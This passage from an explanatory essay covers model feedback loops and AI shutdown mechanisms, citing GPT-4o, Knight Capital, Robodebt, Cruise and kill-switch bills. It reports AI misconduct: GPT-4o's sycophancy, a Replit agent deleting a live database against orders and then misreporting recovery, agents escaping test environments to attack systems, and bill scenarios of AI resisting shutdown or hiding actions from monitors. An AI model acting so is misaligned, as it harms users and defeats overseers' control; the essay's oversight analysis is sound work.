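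The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

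To address the failures it described, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, offer some new models to volunteers first, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics looked good. But it called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings. The account does show that one round of learning from users' approval can contribute to behaviour that harms them, though not that the effect grows over many rounds.

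### Measuring the model's own influence

To find out whether a model improves outcomes, an organisation has to know what would have happened without it. The most reliable method is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns hospitals, wards or teams to work with or without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups instead of checking whether the predictions came true. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show more deaths on the wards that used the model, even though its AUC was higher there.

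Such trials are expensive and can take years. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the time a trial ends, or that the result may not apply to other hospitals. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is cheaper, but any other change in treatment could explain the difference.

An organisation can also withhold an action from a few people chosen at random. Suppose the benefits agency would normally send letters to 700 claimants who score 30 percent. It could leave out 100 of them at random, then review their claims and those of 100 claimants who got letters. It should find about 30 overpayments in the group without letters and 15 in the group with them. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of this size. The experiment would allow about 15 avoidable overpayments, and the affected claimants might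 later have to repay the money. The agency could limit that harm by reviewing their claims early and correcting the payments. It could also train its model on the claims without letters, which would stop the scores from alternating between 30 and 15 percent.

Randomising treatment would be indefensible if it meant withholding something doctors knew could save lives. It is easier to justify when doctors don't know which option is better, or when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. A hospital with too few ECMO machines might hold a lottery among patients whose predicted chances were close to the cut-off. The hospital would learn whether the cut-off made sense, and patients just below it would have a chance of treatment. Nobody could ethically withdraw life support at random to test a coma prognosis, so researchers have to learn from places where doctors continued care and from patients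 who kept receiving it.

When randomisation isn't possible, it helps if the hospital records, for each case, the score, the model version, whether staff saw the score, what they would have done without it and what treatment they gave. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that an earlier prediction may have influenced. It also suggests identifying decisions made without AI and cases where doctors treated a patient despite a poor prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often staff follow the model's advice. If they usually follow it and fewer patients become ill, the model's apparent accuracy may have fallen because staff prevented the illnesses it predicted.

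These records can't fully replace an experiment. Doctors may treat a patient against the model's advice because the patient looks stronger than the recorded facts suggest. Such patients would probably do better than others with the same score, so estimates based on them would exaggerate the benefit of treatment. Discarding every case the model influenced might also leave very little data once most doctors used the model.

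A more fundamental remedy is to predict what would happen under each available treatment. The ECMO model's figure of 9 percent doesn't show whether ECMO would help. If a patient had a 9 percent chance of survival with ECMO and a 1 percent chance without it, doctors might reasonably use it, whereas a patient with a 60 percent chance either way wouldn't need it. These models work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they depend on the records containing every important reason why some patients received treatment and others didn't.

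## How a shutdown mechanism works and what happens without one

Trials, random reviews and better labels can take months or years to correct a fault, but a system that acts automatically can harm thousands of people in a day. A kill switch rapidly stops a system, or cuts off its ability to act, during an incident. The idea comes from heavy industry. Refineries and chemical plants widely use safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, according to *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's November 2026 explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

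Software rarely has a single off switch. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that the term "kill switch" covers a collection of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He considers these actions useless unless a company has decided in advance how it will respond.

### The parts of a kill switch

Suppose a benefits agency much larger than the one in the earlier examples lets a system suspend payments without asking staff. The system sends out 200 suspension notices an hour. A complete kill switch for it might look like this:

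| Part | The agency's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Complaints or spot checks suggest that at least one notice in ten is wrong |
| Person with authority | The duty manager, at any hour and without a meeting |
| Means of stopping | The payments office withdraws the system's permission to suspend payments |
| Scope | All automatic suspensions, but not ordinary payments or new claims |
| Fallback | Payments continue, and caseworkers decide on urgent suspensions |
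| Confirmation | The payments database shows no new suspensions for 15 minutes |
| Conditions for restart | Staff have found the fault, tested the repair and reversed the wrong suspensions |

By the time someone turns a system off, its notices may already have reached a payments database, a printing firm and a debt collector. Each holds its own copy of the instruction and will carry it out even if the model no longer exists. Agencies can easily overlook the need to confirm that the system has stopped, because turning it off seems sufficient. To recall the notices, the agency needs a log of everything the system sent and a way to cancel it at each destination. Some effects, such as a missed rent payment, cannot be undone.

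The agency can also choose how far to go:

- Slowing the system to 20 notices an hour reduces the harm while staff investigate, but some people will still wrongly lose their payments.
- Pausing it holds new notices in a queue. Someone has to check that queue before the restart, or the wrong notices will all go out at once.
- Removing its permissions stops it from suspending payments but leaves the model running, so staff can study what it would have done.
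- Rolling back helps only if the fault is new, and it can be slow, as with GPT-4o.
- A full shutdown turns off the system and all its connections, including any useful functions that were working properly.

### Which delay to cut

If every notice is wrong, the number of wrong notices is

rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt) + notices already queued.

Suppose staff take 6 hours to notice the fault, 2 hours to decide what to do and half an hour to halt the system. Another 300 notices are already waiting at the printing firm. At 200 notices an hour, the total is 200 × 8.5 + 300 = 2,000 wrong notices. The table shows what the agency would gain from each improvement.

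| Improvement | Wrong notices | Notices avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – |
| Halt instantly instead of in half an hour | 1,900 | 100 |
| Cancel the queue | 1,700 | 300 |
| Decide in 15 minutes instead of 2 hours | 1,650 | 350 |
| Detect the fault in 1 hour instead of 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All four | 250 | 1,750 |

Faster detection would prevent the most wrong notices here, and a faster off button would prevent the fewest. The agency could also pause the system as soon as an alarm sounds and hold the notices while it decides what to do. This would avoid the 400 wrong notices otherwise sent during the 2 hours of deciding.

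A cap limits the damage from a fault even if nobody notices the fault. If the agency could send no more than 500 notices before a person approved the next batch, an unnoticed fault could produce at most 500 wrong notices per approval. Staff would have to give that approval about three times in an ordinary eight-hour day, and they would need to check a few notices each time for the approval to be useful.

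The formula is a simplification. If only 30 percent of the notices were wrong, the same delays would produce 600 wrong ones, but the fault would be harder to spot and would probably take longer to detect. The formula also counts every wrong notice equally, although a month-long suspension does more harm than one that staff reverse the next day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

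The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It developed over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
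4. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server and switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it couldn't tell that the orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight could have found the fault before it lost any money. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and the market didn't open until 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

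Knight had enough information early on, but lost the money while staff were deciding what to do. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a crude rule, such as disconnecting after five minutes of unexplained trading, would probably have saved most of the money. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this program.

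American rules already required better controls. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, brokers with direct market access must have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. These controls act as an automatic kill switch. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel all their outstanding orders, though it can't reverse completed trades.

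### Robodebt's three years

Unlike Knight's managers, those running Australia's Robodebt scheme had years to act. The government launched the scheme to recover overpaid benefits, and expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, later investigated. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) contains the commission's overview.

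The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits office with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, the scheme spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, as though they had hidden income while on benefits, and the system would bill them for money they didn't owe.

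| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| September 2016 | The online system launches fully and begins sending 20,000 notifications a week |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The media report many demonstrably wrong debts, and a suicide |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that the law doesn't permit averaging |
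| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged data can't prove a debt without further evidence |
| 19 November 2019 | A minister announces that the government will no longer raise debts on this basis alone |

The problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme became obvious about four months after its full launch, but the government took almost three more years to stop it. A faster off switch would have made almost no difference. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts.

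Some of the stops were also too narrow. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department reworked those cases using other evidence but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

The people who could have stopped Robodebt had promised savings from it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, similarly told Hall that the costs of shutting down give AI companies little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. An agency can weaken this conflict of interest by giving the authority to someone who isn't responsible for the savings and by setting a deadline for the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving departments three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they haven't.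 That rule would have required a documented decision on the August 2018 draft by November 2018, a year before the scheme ended.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

Neither Knight's program nor Robodebt used machine learning; both followed rules that people wrote. They are still useful guides because the harm depended on how fast the system acted, who noticed and who could stop it, and the same factors matter for a trained model.

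Machine learning can make faults harder to find. A lawyer could see what was wrong with Robodebt by reading how it averaged income, but few people could find a fault in a complex model that way. Caetano, Davis and colleagues point out in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (2022) that replacing front-line staff with a model also removes people who would use common sense in an odd case. Management then loses a check on individual decisions and a source of warnings.

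AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software, can also do damage too quickly for anyone to intervene. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

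Lemkin was using the agent himself and had the authority to stop it, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. All the harm came from one action, so cutting the delays in the formula wouldn't have helped. He needed a limit on the agent's permissions, because an instruction not to change anything relies on the agent to follow it. The agent's false answer about the data shows why an operator should confirm a shutdown from outside the agent, for example by checking the database's log.

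### When stopping is dangerous

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, gives a detailed timeline, counted from the moment the taxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
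| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel causes it to begin slowing down |
| 8.8 | It stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

Pulling over was a safety feature meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. But the taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that it also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. If the wheel had not slipped, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

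Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited briefly for remote staff after the collision. Cruise had some reason to want its cars out of the road, since stranded taxis had blocked traffic and Cruise vehicles had got in the way of emergency crews. But a person needs far longer than a twentieth of a second to assess a crash, so the car's default action has to be safe without human input. *ODI Resume* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles after the crash and stated that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the update.

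Staying put isn't always right either, since the car may be on a railway crossing. Cruise's mistake was to let the taxi choose its fallback using the same faulty picture of its surroundings that the fallback was supposed to protect people from. When a system has just hit something it can't identify, there is good reason to distrust its sensors.

Cruise kept its other taxis running after the crash, which its chief executive described as an extremely rare event. California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's permit 22 days later. Koopman thinks Cruise should have taken the fleet off the road on its own initiative. That would have been a sensible precaution, because any car running the same software could have made the same mistake.

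For essential services, losing a system can do as much harm as keeping a faulty one. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. Hospitals went back to paper records and cancelled many appointments, and restoring all the servers took about four months. The shutdown was defensible because the attack might otherwise have spread, but it still harmed patients. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that shutting down a widely used AI model could similarly disrupt the organisations that rely on it, and that they need a plan for this.

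An agency can work out in advance how its system should fail. If a system that suspends payments stops, people continue to receive their money, so it can have a sensitive shutdown trigger. A system that approves payments needs a working replacement before anyone turns it off, because new claimants would receive nothing until someone else approved them.

### From access rights to chips

Many organisations use models that run on somebody else's computers, so they control only some of the ways to stop those models. Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from software and network connections down to chips and power supplies. Each level allows narrow and broad interventions and has an owner with the technical ability to act, who may not be the model's developer. The table applies this idea to a benefits agency that rents its model from a vendor.

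| Level | Owner | Narrow intervention | Broad intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The agency | Withdraw permission to suspend payments | Withdraw all access to the agency's records |
| The model | The vendor | Block one customer's account | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Network | The network operator | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Hardware | The data centre | Disconnect one chip | Cut the power to the whole building |

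The agency should usually start with the interventions at the top left, which it can carry out alone and without affecting anyone else. Broader interventions may stop a fault the agency can't locate, but they can also cut off hospitals or businesses that use the same model.

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting an account could stop someone misusing a commercial model. If an agent has escaped a contained environment without its operator noticing, several owners might have to take broader measures together. Vermeer told Hall that cutting off a system in one place is probably trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible.

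Before ordering a shutdown, the person in charge needs to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to check that it worked. The agency usually can't identify the source until an incident happens, but it can find out the rest beforehand, including whom to call at the vendor at night.

### Keeping the switch separate

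A kill switch shouldn't depend on the system it is meant to stop. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk fell behind during heavy trading, when staff most needed it. It also relied on people to remember each account's limit and notice when a position exceeded it. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left Knight's program with those that had entered it. A separate computer could have made this comparison and cut the connection when a few hundred orders turned into millions.

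The benefits agency can apply the same principle by having the payments office refuse the system's instructions instead of sending the system a command to stop. The payments office should be able to do this even if the system's login page has crashed.

Some proposals require a signal to keep the system running, rather than one to stop it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips in data centres could require a message every minute and stop working if it didn't arrive. The chips would then shut down even if a fault or an attacker cut the line to the switch. But an ordinary network failure would also stop everything, which might be acceptable for a system that suspends benefits but not for one that controls a ventilator.

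### False alarms

The more sensitive the trigger, the more often people will stop a system that is working properly. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose the large agency pauses its system for two hours after each alarm, and only one alarm in ten is real. Ten alarms would delay 3,600 correct notices by up to two hours and prevent 400 wrong suspensions, a trade most people would accept.

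The same trigger would be a bad choice for a car on a motorway, or for a trading system whose customers need to sell. Here an organisation can first slow the system or cap its actions, and shut it down fully only on stronger evidence. It should also record the cause of each false alarm, so that it can reduce their number and avoid alert fatigue.

### Drills

A shutdown plan that nobody has practised may fail in a real incident. Cruise had a response playbook that assigned roles and set out phases. According to a law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, at least one person said staff abandoned the playbook on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". Staff first classified the crash as a minor collision and took about two hours to reclassify it as more serious. Koopman recommends regular practice and notes that the report contains no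 mention of such training.

The benefits agency could extend the alarm test described earlier into a drill that also covers the decision to halt the system and the halt itself. It could run the drill twice a year without warning the duty manager, and time each step to find which delay to cut. The drill should also include an attempt to cancel notices at the printing firm, since the cancel command may stop working after a change of supplier.

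Drills also carry some risk. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery plan. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but, the SEC found, didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, as one did ten months later.

### People who can still do the work

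A fallback needs people who can do the system's job, and organisations often introduce automation to employ fewer of them. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year and contacted employers to check the figures. The scheme aimed to move this work online with as little human involvement as possible. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

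The number of trained staff limits how long a system can stay off. Suppose a model processes 1,000 benefit applications a day, and the agency has kept enough caseworkers to handle 200. A five-day shutdown would leave a backlog of 4,000. If the model could process 1,100 a day after the restart, clearing the backlog would take 40 working days. Managers who expect this will be reluctant to stop the model, even when they should.

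Caseworkers' skills also fade without practice. The agency could send them a tenth of its applications all year round to keep them in practice and provide decisions to compare with the model's. It would have to pay for this every year, even if it never needed the fallback.

Some fallbacks cost much less. The smaller agency that selects 700 claims a year for review could draw them at random if it had to turn off its model. Each quarter, staff would find about 18 overpayments instead of 53. They would miss about £5,250, at £150 per overpayment, and needlessly review 35 more people. The agency can reasonably stop its model on fairly weak evidence, because its caseworkers carry out every review anyway and only the method of choosing claims would change.

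## Who may order a shutdown: laws, proposals and objections

The benefits agency's director can stop its model at any time. The people running Robodebt could also have stopped it but didn't for three years, which is one reason to let somebody outside an organisation make the decision. Public debate about "AI kill switches" often confuses two ideas. One is a duty on whoever builds or runs a high-risk application, such as a hiring model, to be able to stop it. The other is a government's power to order a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The European Union has passed a law that imposes the duty. In the United States, the power exists mainly in bills and recommendations, although the federal government has already improvised a shutdown without them.

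### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act leaves organisations to work out what a safe state is for each system, which can be difficult, as the Cruise crash showed.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build the stop procedure into the system where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider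 and the regulator. An agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

Amsterdam's pilot would probably have met that condition for suspension, since the model was wrongly flagging women more often than men. But the deployer is the first to judge whether its own system meets the condition, and it may delay doing so. Regulators can also order a system off the market. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a benefits agency might face no fine.

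None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as benefits and hiring. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model itself. This is an ordinary market-regulation power, and the Act sets up no special procedure for an emergency lasting hours.

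### Voluntary guidance from NIST

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the American standards agency NIST, advises organisations to set up ways to override, disengage or deactivate systems that don't perform as intended, and to make sure people know who is responsible for doing so. If severe harm is happening or about to happen, the framework advises stopping development and deployment safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

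The framework is voluntary, but the benefits agency could make it binding on its vendor by writing it into the contract, with a named contact and a maximum time to halt. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the framework supports setting risk thresholds but doesn't define an emergency trigger.

### The improvised shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The department relied on export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government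 has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, draws a similar lesson. He writes that the government acted because it had concluded that the models' guardrails couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and that it had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a global shutdown. This is a good argument for writing rules in advance but a weaker one for new powers, because the episode also shows that the government can already stop a model.

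### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines two ideas that people confuse in public debate, the technical ability to shut down a model and the legal authority to order a shutdown. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. The secretary of homeland security could order companies to use these controls after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

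The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds, all of them outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
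- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection, which is better than relying on the company's word. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

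The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill sets maximum fines of $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders and $2 million a day for other violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill covers, $20 million is more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is about 15 percent. A large company might therefore lose more by obeying an order than by paying the fine. If it chose to pay, the government would have to rely on a court, and the bill lets the secretary refer a case to the attorney general.

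### California and the other American proposals

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch. He returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law could require a kill switch. The order didn't itself require any company to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Britain's government rejected a kill switch in September 2026.

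*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and make companies prepare verified plans for shutting their models down. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

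| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | Those developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Powerful models, with thresholds left to legislation |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An emergency that the company refuses to contain |
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security | State officials |
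| Court review | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Depends on the legislation |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders, $2 million a day for other violations | Depends on the legislation |
| Status in early December 2026 | A bill in the House of Representatives | Recommendations only |

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of Johnson's article, reports that California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December and that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". It also lists a less prominent recommendation to give companies 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. This may matter as much as the shutdown power, because a government can't order a shutdown over an incident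 it hasn't heard about. The federal bill would allow 15 days. A system sending 200 wrong notices an hour, like the large benefits agency's, would send 9,600 in 48 hours and 72,000 in 15 days, though the company might well stop it sooner.

Feldgoise and colleagues listed the Lieu and Moran bill in November among several recent proposals in Congress, along with Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Thomas Kean. The Senate has also considered the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by the Republican John Kennedy. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance it in September. Rand Paul blocked it. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026) supports Paul's decision and reports that he wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first. Because a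 single senator can stop a bill under unanimous consent, Paul's objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

On 19 November three members of the House released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI reports that it would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". One of the sponsors described it as a minimum standard to which states could add stronger protections. If the federal and California governments both gained a shutdown power, a company might have to satisfy both before it could switch a model back on.

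### The case for a government power

A company loses money when it shuts down a successful model, but people outside it may bear most of the harm if the model keeps running. Robodebt's managers faced a similar conflict of interest. An official with no stake in the revenue can weigh the loss against the harm more evenly. California's version fits this argument best, since the state would step in only after the company had refused to act.

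A government may also know more than any one company, provided that incidents are reported well. If agents built on the same model attacked a bank, a hospital and a ministry on the same day, each victim might see an isolated fault, and the developer might learn of the attacks last.

It is harder to show that a legal power to order shutdowns would have prevented much harm so far. The agents that escaped in 2026 came from companies that could have shut them down. Detecting the problem quickly mattered more there than legal authority, as it did in the invented example of the agency's 2,000 wrong notices. The case for the power rests mainly on future incidents in which a company delays acting or disputes the danger.

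### Objections and replies

Many critics begin with what would trigger a shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI notes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement rather than measurement. The Lieu and Moran bill is more specific, but its definition of a loss of control sets no minimum level of harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o could arguably meet that definition, because training had pushed it to seek users' approval in a way that OpenAI didn't intend.

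Supporters can reply that the secretary's order must be proportionate, so a flattering chatbot shouldn't lead to a shutdown. Any workable law will leave some room for judgement, and a loose standard that a court can review is still better than having no standard, as was the case in June. Congress could tighten the definition by naming observable events. Bureau of AI suggests some for companies' own use, such as a model acting outside its test environment. The bill calls for two sets of rules every year, one updating which companies and systems the law covers and the other setting out the shutdown abilities and incident reports it requires, but neither redefines a covered incident.

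A second worry is that the government would act too late. The secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", and results from structured testing don't count. If a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the secretary couldn't use this power to keep the model off the market. It is unclear whether the escapes of 2026 would count. They began in tests, and the bill says that red-teaming, or adversarial testing, takes place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't say whether an agent that gets out of one is still being tested.

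Only one of the bill's four kinds of incident requires deaths or financial damage, so the bill is less backward-looking than it seems. A model that hid its actions from a monitor could trigger an order before it hurt anyone. A law based on danger instead of past events, like the SAFE AI Act outline, could allow action even earlier, but its triggers would be vaguer. Legislators can't fully satisfy both objections, but they could allow a short pause after a worrying test result and require an actual incident for a long shutdown.

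Officials might also abuse the power to order a shutdown. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used against foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Critics can cite the case as a recent example of a government punishing an AI company, though supporters can point out that a court intervened.

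Court review may come too late to undo the damage, though. Under the Lieu and Moran bill, a company that had annoyed the government could be offline for a week before the secretary answered its request. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $960 million of it in that week. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, which might discourage some abuse. If orders expired after a few days unless a judge extended them, companies would be better protected, and the government could still act within hours.

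Collateral damage is the objection with the clearest precedent. Commerce aimed its June order at foreign nationals, but the order cut off everyone. The best reply is to plan for measures short of a full shutdown. Under the bill, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, as well as options such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. But the rules don't have to include these options, and a company can't disable one capability in an emergency unless it has built and practised a way to do so.

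The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A switch on those servers would be useless, which is a reason to put it somewhere the model can't reach, such as the network or the power supply. A more serious problem is that attackers would target any switch able to stop a widely used model. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would lower that risk but make the shutdown somewhat slower.

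The hardest objection to answer is that a shutdown order may not reach every copy of a model. TechRound warns that a dangerous capability may already be "out in the wild" by the time a government has the authority to halt it. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and an order to the developer won't stop them. Nor will it stop people from using stolen weights or a model hosted in another country. A shutdown power would still cover models that run on their developers' own servers. Network operators and data centres could block some of the other copies, but only if a government found them. The bill's emergency orders also go to companies that offer large models commercially, not to everyone who runs a copy. To control a model with published weights, governments would have to act before publication.

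### The systems these proposals leave out

None of the American frontier proposals is aimed at the kind of system that has caused most of the documented harm to welfare claimants and job applicants. Amsterdam's whole project cost about €500,000, while the Lieu and Moran bill covers only systems that use at least $100 million of computing power. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would have met the bill's test for economic damage, and Robodebt's refunds of A$746 million suggest that it would have too, but neither system came near the computing threshold.

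| System | Stop procedure under the EU's AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model that screens benefit claims | Probably, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Model that ranks job applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Sepsis model sold as a medical device | Probably, from 2 August 2028 | No |
| Fixed rules like Robodebt's | Probably not | No |
| Share-trading program | No, but EU trading rules require one | No |
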